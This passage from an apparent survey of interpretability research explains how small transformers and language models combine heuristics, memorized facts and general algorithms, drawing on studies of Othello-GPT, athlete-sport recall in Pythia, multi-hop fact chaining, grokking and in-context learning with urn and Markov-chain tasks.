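They traced one rule for the first step in detail. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer shifts the internal board toward "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. An earlier neuron suppresses this one if B4 is empty. The rule makes sense because a disc placed on the edge of the board, as at A4, has often just trapped the discs beside it. But the rule doesn't check the colors of those discs. If the opponent trapped a different line, B4 or C4 may still belong to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

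The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, whereas a general algorithm for flipping discs would treat every row alike. But this is only one rule, and *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study that describes it, only hypothesizes that the network builds the whole board from many such rules. The researchers also saw the estimates for individual squares rise and fall through the early layers, which would happen if the network were adding up unreliable rules. However, they used probes trained on a later layer, and those probes may be less accurate on earlier layers.

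### Counting the patterns that make a move legal

The evidence about the second step is more systematic. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, the empty square is followed by one or more of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs is a separate pattern, and the researchers counted 1,036 of them. They then looked for neurons that are active exactly when certain patterns are present, and scored each neuron with a standard measure:

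F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often one of the neuron's patterns is present when the neuron is active. Recall is how often the neuron is active when one of those patterns is present. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

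These figures may be too low. Counting the patterns for all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036, but 76 of those require one of the four center squares to be empty. Those squares are filled from the start, so the 76 patterns never occur and no neuron can detect them. The same neurons would cover about 81% and 98% of the 960 possible patterns.

Even 98% coverage would not mean that these neurons produce 98% of the network's behavior, because each pattern counts once, however often it comes up in play, and a neuron can detect a pattern perfectly and still have little effect on the output. Ablating pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers one at a time lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5%. Ablating those in the last layer raised it by 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of their corresponding moves, which may even out the probabilities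 of the legal moves.

### Removing all the neurons for a pattern

If several neurons detect the same pattern, removing only one understates their combined effect. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore removed neurons in groups. They first tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, which bases each prediction on the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether E2 is empty. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

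For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal. They set to zero every neuron that responded to the first pattern, according to its tree, and compared positions that contained only the first pattern with positions that contained only the second. The results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block were:

| Effect on the move's probability | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
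|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cases where it lost over 90% of its value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it lost over 99% of its value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons matter for the patterns they detect. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they haven't found all the mechanisms involved. In another test, they replaced the activations of the well-predicted neurons with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas fixing those neurons at their average activations made it much less accurate. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute, though the rest of the network was still working normally.

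Singh and colleagues say that a separate project in 2025 identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board, and they don't consider these circuits rule-based. If they are right, local rules are only part of how the network works out the board. The 2024 researchers had traced only one rule for that step.

The network may also use shortcuts that bypass its representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found that late in the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board representation becomes accurate. Most empty squares are legal moves at that stage, so a rough rule may be enough. The 2024 researchers found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which could support such a rule. The network is also less reliable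 late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

### What eight layers can compute

A simple program would update the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT can't do this, because each layer can only use the output of earlier layers, even when it reads information from earlier moves. Suppose the network finishes computing the board after each move in layer 5. To work out which discs move 20 flips, it needs the board after move 19. But it can't read that finished board until layer 6, which is too late to finish the board after move 20 in layer 5. The network therefore has to work from unfinished boards, and one way to do so is to use rules that are probably right.

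By this argument, Othello-GPT may be close to the best its design allows. In that case, its heuristics would not be evidence that training tends to produce heuristics rather than a compact algorithm when both are possible.

The argument rules out updating the board move by move, but there may be other exact methods. In addition problems, for example, carries can be worked out one column at a time, but a circuit can also compute them all at once. A carry enters the hundreds column if the tens digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to 9 and the units digits add up to 10 or more. With more checks of this kind, the circuit can add longer numbers exactly, up to a fixed length. It is not known whether eight layers can compute Othello's flips in a similar way.

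### When a long list has a short description

Each check in the carry circuit looks like a heuristic on its own, but a short procedure generates the whole set. Computer scientists face the same difficulty with circuits, because a circuit has a fixed size and each input length needs its own. They call a family of circuits *uniform* if a single program can generate all of them. By analogy, a large set of rules could count as one algorithm if a short program could generate it.

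The 960 patterns pass this test because the rule for legal moves generates them all, and together they determine exactly which moves are legal. A network like Othello-GPT needs a way to check each location on the board, so the number of pattern neurons is weak evidence against an algorithm. Whether the rules for different squares are copies of each other is more informative, and the A4 rule is not a copy of the others.

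The network's internal board has a fairly compact description. A standard set of probes uses 192 separate directions in the network's activations, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) builds these directions from one set of components for the squares and another for the states. Its probe was also about 99% accurate, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. This regularity is in how the network stores the board, but the rules it uses to work out each square's state could still be irregular.

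### What carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how models generalize from a few examples of a new task, without inspecting their internals. In their *inductive-bias probe*, they assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each Othello board. For each of 100 sets of labels, they trained a copy of the model further on 100 labeled move sequences and recorded its predictions for other sequences. If the model generalizes from the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, while two that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

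Both scores are 1 for a model that relies on the board and 0 for an uninformative one. The transformer here is larger than Othello-GPT:

| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Started from random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Training on Othello left the first score about the same and lowered the second. The trained model was especially likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. It scored 0.458 at telling such boards apart, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. It therefore seems to generalize partly from the legal moves instead of from the whole board. In a similar experiment, a transformer predicted planetary orbits very accurately, but after further training to predict gravitational force, its predictions followed a different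 wrong formula in each of five samples of solar systems.

The Othello test is narrow because it uses only positions from the first ten moves and the labels are arbitrary. Training on Othello helped some models. A simple recurrent network's first score rose from 0.228 to 0.632, although its second fell from 0.990 to 0.797. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict which color had more discs, the transformer with Othello training was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the one without it. So a model can have information about the board and learn to use it for a new task, even if it doesn't rely on the whole board when generalizing from 100 random labels.

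### A readable board and how the network fills it in

A probe can read the board from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on a version of Othello without flipping, in which any given square ends up with the same color in every game. Probes read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network. But changing the color that the probe read did not make the network produce the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network had never needed to represent a square's color separately from its position.

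In standard Othello, such edits do work. Brodjian and colleagues found them most effective after the fourth and fifth layers and ineffective from the sixth onward. The network therefore seems to compute the board state halfway through its layers and use it to work out the legal moves. This is good evidence that the network uses the board state, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers compute it.

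Chawla and colleagues trained each network on both standard Othello and a variant, such as one in which a move flips only the outermost trapped discs. Editing the network's internal board in one game worked almost as well with a probe trained on the other game as with the game's own probe. The same representation can therefore hold boards produced by different rules, so reading the board accurately doesn't identify the rule the network applied.

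Unusual games can reveal errors that a probe misses. Cao and colleagues describe earlier tests of a network trained on championship games instead of random ones. The network could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another, even though both sequences led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid.

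## Recalling facts, and combining two of them

A model can work out the sum of two numbers from the numbers, or the legal moves in Othello from the position, but it can't work out an athlete's sport from the athlete's name. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball and George Brett plays baseball is almost no help in guessing what a third athlete plays, so a model can answer such questions reliably only if it has stored each pairing. Memorization is therefore the right method for this task, not a failure to learn a better one. Researchers can still study how a network stores the pairings and what else contributes to its answers.

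### Looking up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

The model answers in three stages. Attention heads in the first two layers gather the parts of the name at its last token, so the position of "Jordan" also carries information about "Michael". Five MLP layers then turn the name into a representation from which the sport can be computed with a weighted sum. Finally, attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt. The words before the name do not affect the middle stage.

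The team could therefore study the five MLP layers alone. They fed in the sum of the first-name and surname representations, and read off the sport the way one of the later attention heads does. This reduced model gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names.

The 86% shows that the lookup happens in these layers, but not how much of their capacity it uses. With three possible sports, the answers for 1,500 athletes contain at most 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, these answers would fit into fewer than 700 parameters. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons and 250 million parameters, so nearly all of their capacity must serve other purposes.

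The simplest hypothesis about the lookup was that single neurons recognize whole names. For example, a neuron could compute

ReLU(first name is Michael + surname is Jordan − 1)

which is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. A separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, and large models probably know more facts than they have neurons. The team therefore supposed that each neuron recognizes many names, that each name activates its own combination of neurons, and that these neurons output everything the model knows about the person in one step.

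Three experiments by the Google DeepMind team contradicted this. Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model much worse, although in a one-step lookup the layers wouldn't need each other's output. When the team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, whereas in a one-step lookup the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. A one-step lookup would also require the neurons that supply the sport to the later attention head to combine the first name with the surname themselves. Many of them did respond more to the full name than the two halves could explain, but for the median neuron only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

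The next hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes of similar names, as a hash function does, and later layers look up the code. Scrambling would help because a neuron that only adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname can't tell real names from mixed ones. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both score 3, then Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan together score 6, so at least one of them scores 3 or more.

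This was partly right. The MLP layers' outputs had typically lost 60% to 70% of the names' additive structure. But a probe could read the sport in the early layers, with accuracy that rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and pure scrambling would have prevented this. The early layers also produced larger outputs for names the model knew, whereas scrambling should treat all names alike.

One neuron was easier to describe. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting it to zero lowered that probability to 57%, so the neuron's apparent contribution depends heavily on the type of ablation. The neuron also partly amplifies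 a signal that earlier layers already produced, and it responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

The team concluded that it had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, and Nanda later called the results "fairly negative". Nanda and colleagues recommend treating these layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use its output.

### What there is to find inside a table

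The Google DeepMind team also argued that there may have been few meaningful intermediate results to find. An algorithm's intermediate results, such as the carried 1 in column addition, are meaningful because many inputs share them and they help with all of those inputs. In a pure memorization task, by definition, no shared property of the inputs helps to predict the answer. The network represents the fact that several athletes are called George, but this doesn't explain how it finds their sports.

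Otherwise, an intermediate value can only be an arbitrary mixture of individual cases. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and unrelated values for everyone else. Such a neuron is a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of many such tables. Training has only made the sum correct for each athlete. On this view, the list of athletes and their sports is the full explanation. An early layer can still contain a rough estimate of the sport, because each layer adds to the final answer.

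The team also trained small networks to give random labels to pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all the data. Such failures fit the argument but can't confirm it, because the results would be the same if there were a pattern that nobody had thought to test. The team notes that every rejected hypothesis has many close variants that remain possible.

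The argument also has an exception for facts that share structure. Most English plurals add an "s", so a network needs to memorize only exceptions such as "children". Storing two correlated facts together also takes less space than storing them separately. Even the facts about athletes share some structure, because a surname alone makes it somewhat easier to guess the sport. For mixed tasks like these, one might explain the part that follows rules and count the rest as memorization, though the rest would also include any rules that nobody had found.

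Another approach is to look for weights that matter to only a few examples, as Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* does.

### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found more structure outside the lookup layers. In *Summing Up The Facts*, they studied how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated how much each component added to the logits of the right answer and of various wrong ones. For attention heads, they also calculated how much of this came from the subject ("The Colosseum") and how much from the relation ("is in the country of").

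Some heads draw almost entirely on the subject and raise the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, whatever the question is. Similarly, a head that supplies Michael Jordan's sport still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for his country. Other heads draw on the relation and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Replacing the activations of the strongest of these heads with activations from prompts about other subjects did not reduce performance on average. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation, and the MLP layers at the end of the prompt mainly promote answers of the right kind. Italy gets the highest logit because it is the answer that all these components promote.

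Even simple recall is therefore a mixture in the terms used here. The link from the Colosseum to Italy is memorized, while promoting countries whenever the question asks for one is a heuristic. An invented example shows how hard it is to assign shares to them:

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain and every other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
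| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The subject supplies 60% of Italy's logit, all of its lead over Spain and none of its lead over Rome. Without the relation, the model would have to choose between Italy and Rome, and would lose 50% of its accuracy. Without the subject, it would have to choose among all countries, and would lose nearly 100%. The Shapley values are about 25% for the relation and 75% for the subject.

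Researchers often measure a circuit by how much higher the model scores the right answer than one wrong answer of the same kind. If the wrong answer is Spain, this method would assign the relation a share of zero. Chughtai and colleagues criticize a GPT-2 study on the same grounds. The study compared the right name with the other name in the sentence, which could not show why the model predicts a name at all.

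Their evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts. They counted an answer as correct if it had one of the ten highest logits, though it usually ranked first. They also point out that the mechanism works only from subject to attribute. A fact stored this way doesn't help with the same fact asked in reverse, which may help explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

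### Building a memory for facts

*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, constructs MLPs that store a chosen list of facts, rather than taking apart a trained network. One part of the MLP turns each input, such as "France", into a short code, and the other part expands the code into the answer, "Paris". The code can be a random compression of the answers, so its numbers need not mean anything. The design is therefore clearly organized but has no meaningful intermediate results, which is consistent with the Google DeepMind team's argument.

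The number of parameters the MLP needs grows in proportion to F log F, where F is the number of facts. No method can do better, because choosing one of F answers takes log₂ F bits. For example, 1,000 facts need about 10 bits each and 2,000 need about 11. The number of parameters also depends on how tightly packed the representations of the answers are, since similar representations are harder to tell apart.

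Dugan and colleagues then used fact-storing MLPs in one-layer transformers. After training a transformer, they could replace its MLP with one that held different facts, and the transformer output the new facts without further training, so its factual memory was in the MLP.

But they had to change the transformer's design to achieve this. They removed the connections that let information bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention weights so that attention couldn't store facts. Ordinary language models don't have these restrictions. Their facts may be spread over several kinds of components, and removing one component may also damage other abilities.

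### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

Language models need both rules and isolated facts. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically when a simple network can learn both. In their model, each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed rule determines most labels from a weighted sum of the numbers, but a fraction ε of the labels are random and stand for facts. The network isn't told which labels are random.

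In the training data, the facts look like noisy labels, but a good network must reproduce them. Two error rates measure success, one for the facts in the training set and one for the rule on new examples. A network that learned only the rule would get half of the facts wrong, because a random label agrees with the rule half the time.

A network that computes only a weighted sum can't keep both errors low. Farné and colleagues therefore studied very wide networks in which training changes only the last layer. Such a network bases each prediction on the similarity between the new input and the training examples. If ρ is the overlap between two inputs, a simple formula for this similarity is

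K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

In this setting, many other formulas give the same results as this one, and only the ratio of b to a matters. The overlap ρ is 1 between an input and itself and close to 0 between two different random inputs. If ρ is 0.03, ρ² is only 0.0009, so the term bρ² lets the network adjust its answer to one example with hardly any effect on the others. This is how the network stores facts. The term aρ connects different examples and lets the network learn the rule.

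For networks trained to minimize squared error, the best balance is

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This gives 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 5.28 when half of them are. At this ratio, the network recalls every fact and still learns the rule as well as any network of this type can. Below it, the network can learn the rule equally well only if a penalty on large weights makes it lose some facts. Above it, the network keeps the facts but learns the rule less well. In one case with 10% facts, the lowest error on new examples was 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner.

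If the share of facts stays the same, quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves the error of these networks, but would cut an ideal learner's error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can match the ideal rate while remembering all the facts.

Their last experiment used image networks whose layers can all be trained. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. After training, the researchers froze all but the last layer, then refitted that layer with different penalties on large weights. When the earlier layers had stayed random, the last layer that was best at telling cats from dogs got many of the car labels wrong, but in a trained four-layer network, the best last layer for cats and dogs got them all right.

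This separation may be easier than in language, because all the exceptions were cars and none of the examples of the rule were. Irregular verbs don't look so different from regular ones. The two error rates also don't show whether the network applies the rule to the training examples that follow it or has memorized those too.

### Chaining two facts, or skipping a step

A model can answer a question that requires two facts by recall or by a more general procedure. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it can identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. It could also have a direct association between the song and her name. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two-step route by testing whether mentioning the song made a language model recall Stevie Wonder internally,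 and whether strengthening this recall made it use what it knew about him. For some kinds of question, they found the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first step. The first step became more common in larger models, while the second did not.

In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out direct associations. One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The two steps are to recall her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But Johansson was born in the United States, so her name and the answer often appear together, and the United States is a good guess for many questions about countries.

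The researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same one, which left a set of 7,232. When they tested each model, they also excluded questions that it could answer with the subject removed, and cases in which it wrote out the intermediate answer. A model's score is the share of two-step questions it answers correctly when it knows both of the separate facts:

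| Model | Linked by a country | Linked by a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because about 96% of the questions have a year as their link, while only 166 have a country. If these two types had equal weight, GPT-4o would score 45% on them. These figures are for models from 2024, and later models may do better.

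When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. It therefore had the facts it needed, but often could not combine them without writing down the intermediate answer.

Yang and colleagues also built a similar test without their precautions, and models scored about three times as high on it. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because subjects and answers that appear together may also be better known, which could make the two-step route easier. In an older set of questions about celebrities, 85% had a subject and answer that appeared together at least once in a public training corpus. A shortcut was therefore possible on those questions, but this doesn't show that a model used one.

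The best evidence that a model can combine facts without shortcuts comes from OLMo 7B, whose entire training data is public. Among 110 cases in which OLMo could recall both facts at some point, and probably wasn't guessing, it combined them correctly in 13. In 12 of those, it learned the separate facts first and the combination later, and the subject and answer never appeared together in a training sequence. OLMo therefore does sometimes chain facts, but not often.

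If models can know two facts without combining them, different parts of the network may be responsible for recall and reasoning. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that disabling the parts associated with recall cut recall accuracy by 15% and hardly affected reasoning. Disabling the parts associated with reasoning cut reasoning accuracy by 14%. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so each drop amounts to no more than about five answers. Some of the reasoning questions ask for well-known facts, such as which continent Paris is in, so a model could answer them from memory.

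### Training a network to combine facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing all the facts. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on them from scratch. For 95% of the facts, the training set also included two-step combinations, about seven per fact. The network saw the other 5% only as single facts.

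After 14,000 training steps, the model had learned nearly all of its training examples but solved at most 9.2% of new combinations of facts that it had seen in other combinations. After about 50 times as many steps, it solved almost all of them, a delayed improvement like grokking on modular addition. But after 2 million steps, it still had not learned to combine facts that it had seen only individually.

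Activation patching suggested why. The trained network's lower layers look up the first fact to find the linking entity, and its upper layers use that entity to look up the second fact. A transformer's upper layers can't access facts stored in its lower layers, so any fact used in the second step must also be stored in the upper layers. Training didn't reward the network for storing a second copy of facts that never appeared in combinations, so the procedure it learned works only on facts stored in both places.

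Results from a different task confirmed that the obstacle is where the network stores the facts. When the network had to compare two entities, for example by age, it also learned to use facts it had seen only on their own during training. It can look up both ages at the same time in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

The linking entity could be read from the middle of the network as soon as grokking began, when the network still seemed to get most of its answers from direct associations. The entity's effect on the answer grew during grokking. Yang and colleagues found that the open model Mistral 7B represents the linking entity more often when it is a country than when it is a year. This fits their test scores, but representing the entity doesn't show that the model uses it to find the answer.

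Wang and colleagues explain the switch by efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. Direct association requires storing every combination as well as every single fact. With 7.2 combinations per fact, that means storing 8.2 items for each fact, whereas the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact. Adding more entities increases both totals in the same proportion, and it didn't change how the network generalized. Adding more combinations per fact made the network generalize sooner. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training set. Generalization in this task therefore depends on the ratio of combinations to facts, not the size of the dataset.

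These results may also help explain the gap between countries and years. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on country questions because training texts often combine facts about countries. If so, the models' upper layers may hold second copies of those facts but not of facts about years.

One remedy is to share weights across layers, so that the upper layers can reach the same stored facts as the lower ones. Wang and colleagues found that this improved performance on facts that had not been combined with others in training. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined transformers of this kind and found that, on familiar kinds of combination, networks follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking. It describes grokking as fitting memorized facts into an existing structure. It also found that a network can grok without using the general circuit and can acquire the circuit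 without grokking. A late jump in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has switched from direct associations to chaining facts.

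## Learning from examples in the prompt: a mixture of two known predictors

For some small tasks, we can write both the memorizing method and the general one as formulas, then measure how closely a network's outputs match each. We can't do this when a language model might be either chaining two facts or relying on direct associations, because nobody can write down exactly what it would output in each case. Researchers have to infer its method from indirect signs.

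These tasks involve *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a language model given "3 → 6, 5 → 10, 8 →" may answer "16". It could recognize doubling as a task it learned in training, or work out the rule from the examples alone.

### Two ways to guess the next ball

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on three tasks of this kind in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The simplest uses urns filled with balls of, say, eight types. Before training, the experimenters create between 4 and 4,096 urns, each with random proportions of the eight types, and reuse them throughout training. For each training sequence, they pick one of these urns and make a new series of draws from it, typically 128, putting each ball back. The network has to predict every draw from the ones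 before it.

The *memorizing predictor*, M, knows the contents of every training urn and assumes that the draws come from one of them. It works out how probable each urn is, given the draws so far, and averages the urns' contents accordingly. The *generalizing predictor*, G, assumes that any proportions are equally likely. Its formula is

probability of type k = (n_k + 1) / (n + m)

where n_k is the number of draws of type k so far, n is the number of all draws, and m is the number of types.

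Suppose there are only two colors and two training urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After two red balls and a blue one, the first urn is four times as probable as the second (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 against 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). M therefore weights the urns 0.8 and 0.2, and gives red a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| Draws so far | M's probability of red | G's probability of red |
|---|---|---|
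| 2 red, 1 blue | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the draws come from a training urn, no method can predict better than M on average. But with a new urn that is 60% red, M assigns more and more probability to the wrong urn as the draws continue. "Memorizing" has a wider meaning here than in the earlier cases, because what M stores about an urn helps it predict any number of new sequences from that urn, though not sequences from new urns.

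### Where a network lies between them

To place a network h between the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues use its *relative distance*:

r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)

d_rel = (r + 1) / 2

Here d is the average difference between two sets of predictions. d_rel is 0 if the network behaves exactly like G and 1 if it behaves exactly like M. For example, if the network is 0.3 from G and 0.1 from M, and the two predictors are 0.4 apart, then r = (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.5 and d_rel = 0.75.

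In this example, the network's distances to M and G add up to the distance between M and G, so the network lies on the line between them, three-quarters of the way from G to M. The 75% is a fraction of that distance, not of the network's neurons or correct answers. It also doesn't measure how much the difference between M and G matters in practice, because with enough urns they make nearly the same predictions.

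The measure also assumes that the network is near that line. A network at a distance of 5 from both predictors would also score 0.5, although it resembles neither. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore report the absolute distances too. In the relatively rare cases where the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, they set it to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

With few urns, their networks behaved like M, and with many they behaved like G. With intermediate numbers of urns, the networks first came close to G and later drifted toward M, while their predictions for new urns got worse. This drift is called *transient generalization*. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks, which were inferring a linear formula from examples and labeling an item using either labeled examples in the prompt or labels stored during training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a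 similar effect of task diversity in a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. The test loss rose during training with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100.

A rising relative distance doesn't always mean generalization is getting worse. When Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network on 512 linear formulas, it came closer to both predictors but approached M faster. Its relative distance therefore moved toward memorization even though its outputs were still becoming more like G's.

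### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues then tried to predict the mixture from the number of training steps, N, and the number of tasks. They treat the network's output as a weighted average:

output = p × M + (1 − p) × G

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

In the first term on the right of the second formula, ΔL is how much lower M's loss is than G's on training sequences. This advantage counts for more as training goes on. In the second term, which covers complexity, K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs that implement M and G. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the researchers wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code with any data it needs, and used the compressed size. M's program must include the contents of every training urn, so it gets longer as the number of urns grows, while G's stays the same length.

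An invented example shows how the weights change. Suppose the complexity term is 6 and the loss term is 0.05 × √N:

| Training steps | Loss term | Weight of M |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 14,400 | 6 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 98% |

The simpler predictor dominates at first, and the one that fits the training data better takes over later. In grokking, the network instead memorizes first and generalizes later, because in modular addition both methods get every training answer right and weight decay can favor the more efficient circuit. In the urn task, M predicts the training sequences better than G, so training continues to favor memorization.

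The formula has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. For each combination of task and network settings, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to 80% of a grid of training times and numbers of tasks, then tested the formula on the other 20%. Over 72 such grids, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs for linear formulas. For the labeling task, its average agreement with the networks was 0.92, and for urns the average rank correlation was 0.97. The predicted weight of M also matched the measured relative distance, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

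These figures measure how well the formula describes the networks' behavior, not how much the networks memorized. They also exclude the beginning of training, when no mixture of M and G describes the networks well. In three versions of the labeling task, the formula underestimated memorization because the two programs had about the same compressed size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's program by five in these cases and got a better fit. The compressed size of a Python program is evidently an imperfect guide to how simple a predictor is for a transformer.

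More tasks delay the drift toward M, both because M's program gets longer and because its advantage in loss shrinks. The formula predicts that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. The experimenters trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, but used 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512 to see the drift. These two networks took longer than the formula predicts. With a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped partway between G and M, whereas the formula predicts that they eventually reach M.

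Wider networks memorized more. The fitted formula reflects this in β, which fell exponentially as the MLP got wider. A smaller β reduces the penalty for complexity.

### Four strategies for sequences with an order

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder task in which, unlike with draws from an urn, order matters. The sequences come from Markov chains, in which the current state determines the odds of the next one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of odds, and the network trains on sequences from a fixed set of chains.

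A predictor can now use either how often each state occurs or which state tends to follow each one. It can also either identify the most likely training chains or rely on the prompt alone. The four resulting strategies cover all three of this report's categories. Identifying a training chain is memorization, predicting from the frequency of each state is a heuristic that ignores order, and counting what usually follows the current state is a general algorithm.

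Park and colleagues checked for these strategies in two ways without fitting a mixture. They shuffled the prompt, which should harm only the strategies that use order. They also gave the network sequences from a new chain and tested whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to other random chains, as they should be if it relies on stored chains.

They then found the weighted average of the four predictors that best matched each network's outputs on sequences from training chains. The fits were almost perfect. The network trained on 64 chains moved from counting states to counting which states follow each state. After about 1,000 steps, it began shifting toward identifying training chains.

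Park and colleagues also applied the weights they had fitted on training chains, without refitting them, to the four predictors' outputs on new chains. The resulting mixture closely followed the network's performance on the new chains, including its sudden improvement and later decline. This is possible because each predictor is a formula that gives an output for any sequence, unlike a list of neurons that matter on the training data. But the new chains came from the same random process as the training chains, so the test doesn't cover very different inputs.

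Network size mattered in this task too. A network whose internal lists of numbers were four times as long needed 16 times as many training chains before the general algorithm appeared.

### The mechanisms behind the four strategies

A network's outputs can match a mixture of two formulas even if the network does not contain two separate mechanisms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside two-layer transformers trained on the same kind of task. They mean-ablated one connection at a time and kept those whose ablation changed the output most.

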